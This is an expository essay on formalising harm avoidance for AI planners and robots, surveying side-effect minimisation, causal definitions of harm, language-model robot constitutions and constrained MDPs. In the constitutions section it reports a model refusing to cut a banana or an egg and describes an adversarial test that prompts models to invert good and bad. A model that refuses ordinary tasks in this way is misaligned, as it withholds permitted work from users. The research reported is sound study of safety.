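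Weld and Etzioni considered wasting resources a form of harm, so they proposed a third constraint, min-consume, which would require the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible. They didn't work out an algorithm for it. Like a utility function, it may force the planner to compare every plan that reaches the goal, in this case to find the one that uses the least of the resource.

A fixed limit, such as "use at most four eggs", would avoid the comparison, because the planner could check it by counting the eggs used in one plan. But somebody would have to choose the limit for each task, and the agent could still waste eggs within that limit.

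### Counting every change

With dont-disturb and restore, a person has to name each condition worth protecting. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) asked how a planner could avoid side effects that nobody had listed. They described the problem as overlooked in classical planning and didn't cite Weld and Etzioni. They suggested it was overlooked partly because people usually write a planner's model of the world by hand for a single task. Such a model often has no symbol for a vase that the robot might break, so the planner can't represent the damage. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete goals may become an important problem for future symbolic planners.

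Klassen and colleagues started with the simplest definition. A fluent is a fact that can change, and a fluent side effect is any fluent whose final value differs from its initial value when the goal didn't require the change. A fluent-preserving plan has the fewest such changes. This resembles a restore constraint on every fact, except that the planner minimizes the violations instead of trying to repair them afterwards. The planner would choose Ay over Ax, and if each egg is a separate fact, it would break as few eggs as possible.

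An ordinary planner that minimizes cost can find these plans if a program first rewrites the problem. In the new problem, the planner reaches the original goal, takes a special "end" action, and then must tick off every fact that the goal doesn't mention. Ticking off an unchanged fact costs 0, and a changed one costs 1. The original actions cost 0, so the lowest-cost plan is the one with the fewest side effects, even if it takes a very long detour to avoid one small change.

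*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025) corrected this by minimizing the ordinary cost of a plan plus a weight times the number of changed facts. It compared two ways of counting changes. The "lazy" method compares the final state with the starting state, as restore does. The "eager" method adds a penalty whenever an action moves a fact away from its starting value, even if a later action puts it back. It therefore penalizes the uncompressing step in "uncompress, print, compress", so it acts as a softer version of dont-disturb.

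On 1,847 standard problems, a planner that minimized only ordinary cost solved 948. With equal weight on cost and changes, it solved 893 using the eager method, which counts changes approximately, and 123 using the lazy method, which counts them exactly. The exact count is much harder to minimize, but doing so could make a real difference where it was feasible. In one satellite problem, the lowest-cost plan cost 9 and changed eight facts, while another plan cost 12 and changed three.

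In most of the problems, the plan with the lowest total action cost made as few changes as the plans that Pozanco and colleagues optimized to minimize changes. This doesn't show that side effects are rare, because the test problems mostly describe only what their tasks need and so leave little else for a plan to change.

### What other agents can still do

A more basic fault of counting changes is that a moved cup counts as much as a broken vase. A designer could weight each fact, but would again have to judge conditions one by one. Klassen and colleagues proposed judging a change by its effect on the other agents who share the environment. They assume that one agent carries out its plan before another acts, like roommates who take turns using a kitchen.

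A plan has a goal side effect on another agent if that agent could have reached some goal from the starting state but can't reach it after the plan. It has a policy side effect if the agent's existing way of reaching the goal no longer works. A goal side effect is also a policy side effect for any method that would have worked, but a policy side effect isn't always a goal side effect, because the agent may have another way to reach the goal. The planner receives a list of possible goals, each with the agent who might pursue it and a weight, which can represent how likely the goal is or how much it matters. It then searches for a plan that minimizes the total weight of the goals that become unreachable.

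Klassen and colleagues illustrate this with a robot truck that leaks oil on every square it touches as it drives to a factory. Animals can't cross the oil. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, it blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan that uses this ability well blocks only one goal. The raccoon can still reach the fountain but has to take a different route, so this plan has one goal side effect and two policy side effects.

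To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues again rewrite the problem for an ordinary planner. For policy side effects, the planner uses regression to check whether the rest of the other agent's plan could still succeed. For goal side effects, the planner reaches the main goal, saves a copy of the state, and then acts as each of the other agents in turn, trying to reach that agent's goal. After each attempt, it resets the state to the copy. It incurs a penalty for every goal it gives up on.

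They tried the method on the truck problem and on versions of three standard planning domains. Added up over the ten distinct problems, the results were:

| What the planner minimized | Other agents' plans blocked (of 52) | Other agents' goals blocked (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond ordinary planning | 40 | 6 |
| Changed facts | 33 | 4 |
| Policy side effects | 11 | not reported |
| Goal side effects | not reported | 1 |

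Minimizing changes helped other agents only a little, and in one problem it cut the number of changed facts from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Klassen and colleagues presented the experiments as a proof of concept and warned that the results depend heavily on the chosen problems. Ordinary planning took half a second or less on each problem, while planning to avoid goal side effects took between 14 and 97 seconds. Irrelevant objects also slowed the method. Adding two duplicates of every object in a storage problem raised the time to find the plan with the fewest changes from 7 seconds to 164.

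Goal side effects measure lost opportunities better than they measure injuries. If a robot breaks Sam's arm and Sam can still reach every goal on the list, the plan has no goal side effects. A goal also counts as reachable no matter how much harder it has become, although Klassen and colleagues note that a designer could add costs to the definition. The planner checks only what each agent could do immediately after the plan, so it may miss damage that shows up several tasks later.

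People can also lose knowledge even if the agent restores the physical world. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) study side effects on what agents know or believe. Suppose a woman sees a robot take her keys from a drawer and leaves before it puts them back. The robot has satisfied any restore constraint on the keys, but she now has a false belief about where they are. The researchers extended a method from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to avoid some such effects in certain cases. They regard the general problem as open.

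The robot also needs a source for its list of other agents' goals. Klassen and colleagues warn that protecting the goals on the list might lead a robot to disrupt the environment more than it otherwise would, and so block goals that nobody thought to include.

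## Deciding what counts as harm when no list of conditions is complete

Dont-disturb and restore protect only the conditions that a user writes down, and Gordon's model checker has the same limit. She calls an agent Asimovian if it can verify, reasonably efficiently, that the properties its user specified still hold after it changes its plan. Those properties don't have to concern harm, so a planetary rover could qualify by verifying that it still never drops a rock sample, if its user had specified that.

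This leaves the designer to define most of the First Law. She must think of every property that matters and decide what each one covers. For example, she must decide whether the rule "Never delete a user's file" also forbids a program from overwriting the file or encrypting it with a key that the user doesn't have.

She must also connect the words in the property to something the machine can sense. Robin Murphy, a rescue robotics researcher, gives an example in CRASAR's web post *Beyond Asimov* (2009). A researcher told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people, but the robot was detecting and avoiding heat sources. A model checker could have proved that this robot never touches a "person", but the proof would have been about warm objects. It would have covered radiators, and the robot might still have run into someone in a thick winter coat.

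Later researchers have tried to replace the list of properties with more general approaches: a test of what a plan causes, a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, or rules in English that a language model interprets. These approaches can give different answers even in a simple case. Suppose a care robot is beside a patient, Ruth, when she gets out of bed and loses her balance. She will fall and break her hip unless the robot grips her arm and holds her back, but the grip will bruise her arm.

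With user-supplied properties, the verdict depends on which properties the designer wrote. "The robot never bruises a patient" requires the robot to let Ruth fall, because holding her would bruise her, while "a patient within the robot's reach never falls" requires it to hold her. If the designer writes both, the robot has no permitted action.

### The do-no-harm principle for plans

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, took principles that philosophers use to judge single actions and applied them to whole plans. The designer gives each fact and action a negative number if it is morally bad, zero if it is indifferent and a positive number if it is good. The planning language also includes timed events that happen whatever the agent does, so it drops the classical assumption that only the agent changes the world.

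Under their do-no-harm principle, a plan π may end with a bad fact only if the agent's actions made no difference to it. Let u(f) be the number for a fact f, and let s be the final state of π. Let π′ be any plan that results from replacing some of the actions in π with "do nothing", and let s′ be its final state. The plan π is permissible if, for every f with u(f) < 0 and every such π′:

if s ⊨ f, then s′ ⊨ f

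If skipping one action makes a later action impossible, the agent skips that one too.

The baseline is therefore what would have happened without parts of the plan, rather than the starting state. This matters when an agent removes a bad condition and then brings it back. Suppose a robot lifts a patient off the floor and then drops her. She was on the floor at the start, so a restore constraint doesn't protect her. The do-no-harm principle forbids the plan, because she would have stayed off the floor if the robot had skipped the second action.

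The test covers every combination of skipped actions because two actions can each be enough to cause the same harm. For example, a robot might give a patient two overdoses, either of which would poison her. Skipping one would still leave her poisoned, so the test has to skip both to show that the plan poisoned her.

Lindner and colleagues applied the principle to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Pulling the lever is impermissible because the person on the side track would live if the bystander skipped that action. Doing nothing is always permissible under this principle because an empty plan has no actions to skip.

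The principle therefore covers only the injury clause. To cover both clauses, Lindner and colleagues defined an "Asimovian" principle, under which a plan fails if it ends with a bad fact that some other available plan would have avoided. No plan passes in the trolley problem, because each choice leads to a death that the other would have prevented.

Another variant, the do-no-instrumental-harm principle, allows harm as a side effect but not as a means to the agent's goal. In the trolley problem, it permits pulling the lever to divert the trolley from five people to one man, because his death does nothing to save the five. In the footbridge version, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man onto the track, where his body stops the trolley. The principle forbids this because the harm to him is the means of saving them.

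The principle of double effect also requires that the action itself be good or neutral, that the agent intend something good and nothing bad, and that the good consequences sufficiently outweigh the bad ones.

To apply these principles to Ruth's fall, the designer needs a model that treats the fall as a timed event the robot can prevent. Suppose the designer assigns +10 to an intact hip, −10 to a broken hip, +1 to an unbruised arm and −1 to a bruised arm.

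Holding Ruth fails the do-no-harm principle because her arm would not be bruised if the robot didn't grip it, while letting her fall passes. Both fail the Asimovian principle, so the robot would need another option, such as a padded support that prevents the fall without bruising her. Holding her passes do-no-instrumental-harm because the grip prevents the fall and the bruise plays no part in preventing it. It also passes double effect, with a total of +9, if the designer considers holding a patient at least morally neutral.

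These verdicts can change with the numbers the designer assigns. If "restrained" also gets a negative number, and Ruth is still restrained when the plan ends, her restraint is a harm used to prevent the fall, so holding her fails do-no-instrumental-harm. The principle is used to determine what the plan caused, but a person still has to decide which facts are bad. The numbers also count only in the final state, so pain that stops earlier has no weight unless the designer adds a fact to record it.

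Checking the do-no-harm principle by brute force means simulating up to 2<sup>n</sup> versions of a plan with n actions, each skipping a different combination of actions. For 20 actions, that is over a million versions. A single version that reveals a violation is enough to reject the plan, and simulating it takes little time. This puts the problem in co-NP, the class of problems where a program can quickly check a proof of a "no" answer, though finding that proof may take exponential time.

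The Asimovian principle is harder to check because the alternatives include every plan the agent could have made. Finding out whether any of them avoids a broken hip is itself a planning problem. Planning of this kind is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. Covering the inaction clause therefore probably takes more computation as well as a richer model.

A planner also needs to find permissible plans, since checking finished ones may only lead to repeated rejections. In *Moral Planning*, a student project at the University of Freiburg, Benninger (2018) described and evaluated several ways to generate plans that satisfy the do-no-harm principle.

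### Harm as being worse off than one would have been

Do-no-harm treats each bad fact separately, so it forbids the bruise without considering the broken hip. On the most widely accepted account of harm in philosophy, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall had the agent not taken it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a quantity that a program can calculate.

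Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, so a program that evaluates only outcomes can't distinguish them. Doctors prefer treatment 1, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it, while treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived.

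The calculation requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and some random factors. Given what happened, the program works out how likely each possible value of the random factors is. It then changes the action, keeps the random factors the same and recalculates the outcome.

Let a be the agent's action, y the outcome and U the person's utility. Let ā be a default action for comparison, and let Y<sub>ā</sub> be the outcome that the default would have produced. Leaving out background facts about the person, the harm is:

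h(a, y) = Σ<sub>y′</sub> P(Y<sub>ā</sub> = y′ | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y′) − U(a, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default might have produced. Each outcome contributes the utility that the person lost by not getting it, weighted by its probability. If an outcome would have been worse for her, the max makes its contribution zero. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit.

In the treatment example, survival has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0, and the default is no treatment. Averaged over patients, the results are:

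| | Recovery rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The harm of 0.1 is the 50% of patients who would have recovered untreated multiplied by the 20% whom the treatment kills. For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which is the increase in the recovery rate from 50% without treatment to 80% with it. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal increase in benefit.

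They correct this by subtracting a penalty:

V = U − λh

The number λ sets how averse the agent is to causing harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

Richens and colleagues prove that simpler fixes, such as giving deaths after treatment 2 a lower score, cannot work in general. Their result covers any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. If the person cares to some degree about outcomes, and the agent has at least two alternatives to the default, some change in the environment will make the agent's best-scoring action needlessly harmful. This means that another action would have offered at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. The result holds even if the agent retrains after the change.

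Richens and colleagues applied the penalty to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, built from randomized trial results. Compared with the dose that reduced symptoms most, a somewhat lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the benefit by only 2%.

No trial can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so trial data alone may not determine a treatment's expected harm. Trials that recorded only deaths would produce the same data for treatments 1 and 2, and those data would be consistent with an expected harm anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The figures of 0 and 0.1 come from knowing how each treatment works. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent has the right causal model, but they also describe how to calculate an upper limit on the harm when it doesn't.

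Suppose that for Ruth, being unhurt has a utility of 1, a bruise 0.8 and a broken hip 0. If the default is doing nothing and she would certainly have fallen, holding her does her no harm and gives her a benefit of 0.8, as most people would probably expect.

The robot can't be certain that she would have fallen, though. If the probability is p, the expected benefit of holding her is 0.8p and the expected harm is 0.2(1 − p). Without a harm penalty, holding her is the better choice whenever p is above 20%. With λ = 10, the threshold rises to about 73%, so a penalty meant to keep the robot from causing harm also makes it less likely to step in.

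**Choosing the default.** Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. He would have been better off with them, but few people would say she harmed him. Richens and colleagues set the default to not giving him the clubs, so the harm is zero. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is handing them over, so keeping them harms him.

Richens and colleagues consider this flexibility a strength and don't offer a general method for choosing the default, which leaves a large decision to the designer. If the robot lets Ruth fall, the harm is zero when the default is doing nothing and 0.8 when the default is holding her. The formula can therefore express the inaction clause only if somebody has already decided that the robot has a duty to act.

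In a case of pre-emption, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the formula gives a harm of zero, although Alice clearly harmed him. Richens and colleagues solve this by calculating harm along chosen causal paths. They ignore the effect of Alice's theft on Eve and ask what would have happened if neither Alice nor Eve had robbed him.

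The analyst then has to choose the paths, and the equations alone can't settle the choice. In one case, Alice steals $1 from Bob because she knows that Eve, another thief, is about to steal $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Richens and colleagues show that the same causal equations describe both cases. They find that Alice harmed Bob in the robbery, where they ignore the effect on Eve, but not in the shooting, where they include it. The cases differ in why Alice acted. In Ruth's case, similarly, the direct harm is 0.2 if the analyst ignores the effect of the grip on her fall and zero if the analyst includes it.

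### Causes of harm and a default level of well-being

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, also use causal models, but they compare the result with a default utility instead of a default action. The default utility, d, is roughly how well off the person could reasonably expect to be. An action that leads to outcome o harms someone if two conditions hold:

- H1: the utility of o is less than d.
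- H2: taking the action rather than some alternative caused o rather than a better outcome.

For strict harm there is one more condition:

- H3: the alternative would not in fact have led to something worse than o.

H2 relies on a technical definition of "caused". The analyst changes the action and may hold any other variables at their actual values. If the outcome then changes, the action was a cause. In the golf-club theft, the analyst holds fixed the fact that Eve didn't rob Bob. Bob would then still have his clubs if Alice hadn't stolen them, so Alice caused the loss.

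Beckers and colleagues illustrate the default with a customer who doesn't tip his waiter. In the United States a waiter normally expects a tip, so his default utility includes one, and the customer harms him. In countries where waiters don't expect tips, the same behaviour does no harm.

One of their cases closely resembles Ruth's. An autonomous car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take control. The car drives into the safety fence and injures him. Being unhurt has a utility of 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and hitting the vehicle 0. With a default utility of 1, the car harmed Bob, but it didn't strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse.

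Bob disagrees, because he thinks he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If the model includes "alert Bob" as a third option, and Bob is right about his driving, then the crash into the fence is a strict harm. Beckers and colleagues show that the dispute is about which options belong in the model, but they don't try to settle it.

In the same way, if Ruth's default is being unhurt, holding her is a harm but not a strict harm. It becomes a strict harm if she would have steadied herself had the robot offered her an arm to lean on, and the robot could have done so. Letting her fall is a strict harm because the robot could have held her and left her with only a bruise. The definition can therefore count a failure to act as harm without a separate rule for inaction. But if the designer sets Ruth's default utility at 0.8, perhaps because patients on this ward often get bruises,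 holding her does not count as harm.

The two groups have criticized each other's definitions, and they disagree mostly about defaults. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a medicine that causes a rare allergic reaction much worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines and the doctor did so, the actual and default actions are the same, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues answer that the question is about the treatment itself, so the right comparison is with no treatment. That comparison gives the expected verdict, but the analyst must already understand what the question means to choose it.

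Richens and colleagues offer their own counterexamples. In one, Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve, out of pity, gives him the same amount. Bob ends up as well off as he started, so if that is his default utility, H1 fails and the theft counts as harmless. Raising the default solves this only if the default rises with the amount Alice stole.

In another example, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. H2 lets the analyst hold fixed that the second sniper didn't fire. A rescue then appears to have been possible, so H2 counts the officer as having harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues reject this verdict because the soldier would have died either way.

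Deciding whether harm occurred under this definition is also intractable in the worst case. Beckers and colleagues expect this to matter little, because most disputes about harm involve only a few variables with a few values each, so a program can check every possibility. Richens and colleagues point out that this approach rules out models with continuous quantities, such as the one for drug doses. The yes-or-no definition can't rank one harm above another, so Beckers and colleagues extended it to amounts of harm in *Quantifying Harm* (2022).

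A robot might use either definition to choose an action, but both need a causal model of the situation, a utility for each outcome and a default. In a hospital ward, somebody would have to supply these for falls, spilled coffee, medication and everything else the robot might encounter.

### Rules in ordinary language

Language models can reduce the need for much of this modelling, because they can apply a rule in English to a situation nobody described in advance. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this approach in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that a designer puts into a model's prompt. The model receives the rules, a description of the situation (usually an image) and a proposed instruction, and decides whether the instruction violates the rules. It can also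 give a reason, cite the rule and suggest a safer instruction.

Sermanet and colleagues generated most of their rules automatically. They started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. One model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator edited the photograph to match. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. Another program combined the rules, leaving out any that repeated or conflicted with earlier ones.

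A model also amended the rules by repeatedly generating a situation in which a rule gives a bad result and writing an exception to handle it. For the First Law, it generated the case of a robot surgeon that refuses to perform a life-saving operation because cutting the patient would injure her. The amended law allows actions that minimize harm.

The ASIMOV benchmark compares such judgments with people's. Its questions come from the altered photographs, hospital reports of injuries, and ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction. The score is the percentage of instructions on which the model and the human raters agree. An adversarial version prompts the model to reverse its sense of good and bad but still follow its constitution strictly.

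These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules generated from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

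In normal conditions, the longest constitution improved agreement by only about four percentage points, less than the averages suggest. Most of the average improvement comes from the adversarial test. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this test puts the model without a constitution at a disadvantage, because that model is asked whether an instruction is undesirable rather than whether it breaks a rule.

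Amending the Three Laws made them perform worse on this benchmark. One possible reason is that "minimize harm" leaves more to the model's judgment than "may not injure", which is risky when the prompt has reversed that judgment. In a separate test of only seven driving situations, five rounds of amendments raised the score of a four-law version from 71.4% to 100%.

In live trials, even simple rules could be hard to interpret. The model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because of a rule against harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues describe the egg case as a moral question on which people disagree. They conclude that no constitution is perfect and that a model needs common sense to interpret one.

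In Ruth's case, the designer needs no equations, utilities or default action, but can't work out the verdict without running the model. One constitution that Sermanet and colleagues generated requires the robot to put human safety first and to get consent before performing any action, but Ruth will hit the floor before she can answer. The verdict depends on which rule the model gives priority, and that might change with a different model or a slightly different prompt.

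The robot also has to see that she is falling and react in time. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests related abilities with ASIMOV-2.0, a new version of the benchmark. ASIMOV-2.0 has 319 written scenarios based on hospital injury reports, 287 generated videos in which a safe situation becomes dangerous, and 164 images that test whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot's body.

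GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models tested in September 2025, identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging whether an action would make the injury more or less likely, with a best score of 74%. This judgment matters more for Ruth, because the robot has to predict what its grip will do. Claude Opus 4.1 was also 27 percentage points less accurate at recognizing danger in videos than in text, and GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate.

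Jindal and colleagues also asked for the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from those of human raters by 0.75 seconds on average. That accuracy may be good enough for a pan left on a hot stove, but a fall can be over in about a second.

On the images, models pointed to objects that broke the robot's stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues found the most errors in rules about the shape and type of the robot's gripper. So a model could correctly decide to hold Ruth but choose a grip that the robot's hand can't manage safely. Training the models to reason about such limits before answering reduced the errors.

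Newer models may well do better. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, Google DeepMind added a test called ASIMOV-Agentic when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *ARC* argues that such tests check a model's behaviour under test conditions but can't establish what a specific robot is authorized to do at a specific site. Somebody would still have to decide whether Ruth's robot may restrain patients on that ward at all.

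## Applying the constraint when outcomes are uncertain

Weld and Etzioni's softbot relies on the tape drive working every time. If one tape write in 1,000 fails without an error message, the plan "write paper.tex to tape, then delete it" has two possible outcomes, one of which loses the file. A planner that requires dont-disturb to hold in every possible outcome must reject the plan.

The softbot could check the tape backup before deleting the file. If the backup fails one time in 1,000 and the check misses one failure in 1,000, the chance of losing the file's contents falls to one in a million. The planner must still reject the plan because the risk isn't zero. Further checks would lower the risk without removing it, so a softbot under this rule can never delete a file that was on disk at the start and had no backup.

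A designer might tell the planner to ignore risks that small, but they accumulate. If each action does harm with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one harm in n actions is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each action has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is about 9.5% over 100,000 actions and about 63% over a million. To keep that chance below 1% over 100,000 actions, each action's risk must be no more than about one in ten million. Even if the risks aren't independent, the chance of at least one harm can't exceed the sum of the individual risks. A designer can therefore set a total risk budget and subtract each action's risk from it.

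### Electric Elves and the decision to ask

*Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) responds to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms with a method for agents that can't predict what will happen. The agents worked in an office, and much of their uncertainty was about people. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the system, Electric Elves, which the researchers' group at the University of Southern California used for over six months.

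Each user had a software agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order meals and offer its user as a speaker for an open presentation slot. Friday could track its user's location through a GPS device connected to a handheld computer, but it often couldn't determine for certain where she was or what she intended to do. It couldn't keep asking her, because the interruptions took up her time. The harm at stake was mostly wasted time and annoyance, which is even further from what Asimov meant by "harm" than a lost file is.

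Scerri and colleagues first had Friday commit to either deciding alone or handing the decision to the user and waiting. They report that this failed dramatically. A user who didn't reply could hold up everyone who depended on the decision, and an agent that had to decide without the right information could decide badly.

They replaced the single choice with a sequence. Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting if she doesn't reply, and decide alone if she still hasn't replied by the new time. To choose the best sequence, Friday used a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of decisions with uncertain results. An MDP has four parts:

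- a set of states
- the actions available in each state
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, which is negative if the action has a cost.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so anything relevant from the past must be part of the state. A policy assigns an action to every state. The best policy gives the highest expected total reward, and for a task that ends, the value V of each state under that policy satisfies:

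V(s) = max<sub>a</sub> [R(s, a) + Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the average value of the states that action may lead to.

Suppose Friday's user, Dana, may be late for a meeting, and Friday has to decide whether to cancel it. When Friday decides alone, it is wrong 20% of the time, and a wrong decision results in a loss of 60. Asking Dana adds a loss of 2, and she replies in time 70% of the time, always correctly. If nobody decides, the loss is 40. Postponing the meeting adds a loss of 5 and gives her another 70% chance to reply.

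| Strategy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Decide alone | 0.2 × 60 = 12 |
| Ask and wait | 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 14 |
| Ask, then decide alone if she doesn't reply | 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5.6 |
| Ask, postpone if she doesn't reply, then decide alone if she still doesn't | 2 + 0.3 × (5 + 0.3 × 12) ≈ 4.6 |

The two choices in the original system are the worst of the four. An MDP algorithm finds the best of the four by working backwards from the last decision. Once Dana has failed to reply, the average penalty is 12 for deciding alone and 8.6 for postponing, so Friday should postpone. The algorithm then uses 8.6 as the penalty for getting no reply when it works out whether Friday should ask her at all.

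Weld and Etzioni had avoided this kind of optimization as too demanding, but it was practical for Electric Elves, where the MDPs ran around the clock for several months and made many thousands of decisions. Scerri and colleagues considered these decisions consistently sensible, although they had built the system themselves for their own group. In their experiments, Friday made more decisions alone as the penalty for handing them over rose. Less predictably, Friday also acted alone more often when the penalty for changing the team's arrangements was very low or very high than when it was in between.

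An MDP can weigh only the harms included in its reward function. Friday's covered wrong decisions, poor coordination and changes of plan, but it had no term for privacy, although Friday posted its user's location on a web page. When Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) looked back at the project in *Electric Elves*, privacy was one of the main subjects of their lessons.

### Adding constraints to the MDP

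Some users wanted a guarantee that particular decisions would be left to them, whatever the expected costs. Pynadath and Tambe therefore introduced four types of safety constraint, which forbid or require certain behaviour. They modified the standard algorithms for finding the best policy so that the policy obeys these constraints, and proved the new algorithm correct.

If Dana forbids Friday to decide alone about meetings with her director, a planner can remove that option before it compares the others. The best remaining strategy is to ask her, postpone the meeting if she doesn't reply, and go on waiting. Its expected cost is 2 + 0.3 × (5 + 0.3 × 40) = 7.1, compared with 4.6 before the option was removed. Dana accepts the extra 2.5 in return for a guarantee that Friday won't decide alone about these meetings.

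She could get the same behaviour by raising the penalty for a wrong decision, but unlike the ban, this would require her to estimate Friday's error rate and set the penalty to match. At an error rate of 20%, Friday would keep waiting only if the penalty were above 200, because 20% of 200 equals the penalty of 40 for leaving the matter undecided. If the error rate fell to 10%, the penalty for a wrong decision would have to be above 400.

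Forbidding a result is harder. Suppose Dana forbids the state in which her director is waiting for a meeting nobody else attends. The planner must remove every action that might lead to that state. If this leaves an earlier state with no permitted action, the planner must forbid that state too, and repeat the process back to the start. If a network failure could stop any message from arriving, every action might lead to the forbidden state, and no policy satisfies the constraint.

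A ban works much better on an agent's actions than on their results. A designer can guarantee that a robot never exceeds walking pace, as long as its motors and brakes work, but not that nobody ever trips over it. The injury clause concerns results, so a designer who wants a guarantee usually has to replace the clause with rules about actions and hope that they prevent most injuries.

*Augmenting Markov Decision Processes with Advising* describes Advice-MDPs, which let a user forbid an action in particular situations or mark states as desired, undesired or forbidden. "Undesired" seems more realistic than "forbidden" for an outcome that the agent can make unlikely but can't rule out. The user gives the advice once, and the planner applies it to many plans.

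### When a person's order makes the outcome worse

An agent may also be uncertain whether an order will cause harm. In *Asimovian Multiagents*, Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues (2007) applied Asimov's first two laws to teams of people and software agents, after such teams had failed unexpectedly. They identified three difficulties: Asimov wrote the laws for one robot dealing with one person, the laws leave "harm" abstract, and real agents and people have imperfect information. They focused on the third and argued that an agent must detect and resolve its own uncertainty while still obeying the laws. They illustrated this in two domains, making the laws concrete differently in each.

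Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) report in *RIAACT* that human advice sometimes made a team of agents perform worse in simulated disasters. They conclude that the team can neither accept nor reject human input blindly. An agent may also be wrong to refuse an order because it seems harmful.

Suppose a fire commander orders a team of agents to move its engines from a block of flats to a warehouse. If she is mistaken, obeying leaves four people injured. If she is right, perhaps because she knows the flats are empty, refusing leaves six people injured. Let q be the probability that she is right. The expected number of injuries is then 4(1 − q) if the team obeys and 6q if it refuses, so obeying is better when q is above 40%.

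The team could also ask her to confirm. If her answer settles the question but the delay causes one injury, asking is the best choice whenever q is between about 17% and 75%. At q = 50%, the expected number of injuries is two for obeying, three for refusing and one for asking. Outside that range, the team is already confident enough that asking would cause more injuries than it prevents, on average.

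This assumes the commander can answer, but in a fire she may be as hard to reach as Dana. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe argued that earlier work on sharing decisions between agents and people had not addressed such problems when time is short.

### Expected cost, a cap and a ban

A designer who has estimated the risks still has to decide how the robot should use those estimates. For example, a hospital robot delivering medicine might knock somebody over on the way. It can drive fast, drive slowly or stay where it is until a nurse collects the medicine.

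| Option | Delivery time | Probability of injuring someone |
|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 2 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Drive slowly | 6 minutes | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stay put | 30 minutes | 0 |

**Expected cost.** The designer gives each minute of delay a cost of 1 and each injury a cost of 10,000. Driving fast then has an expected cost of 2 + 1 = 3, compared with 6.01 for driving slowly and 30 for staying put, so the robot drives fast.

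Under a cap on the probability of harm, the robot takes the quickest option with a risk of at most 1 in 100,000. Driving fast exceeds this cap, so the robot drives slowly.

**An absolute ban.** The robot may do nothing that could injure anyone, so it stays put.

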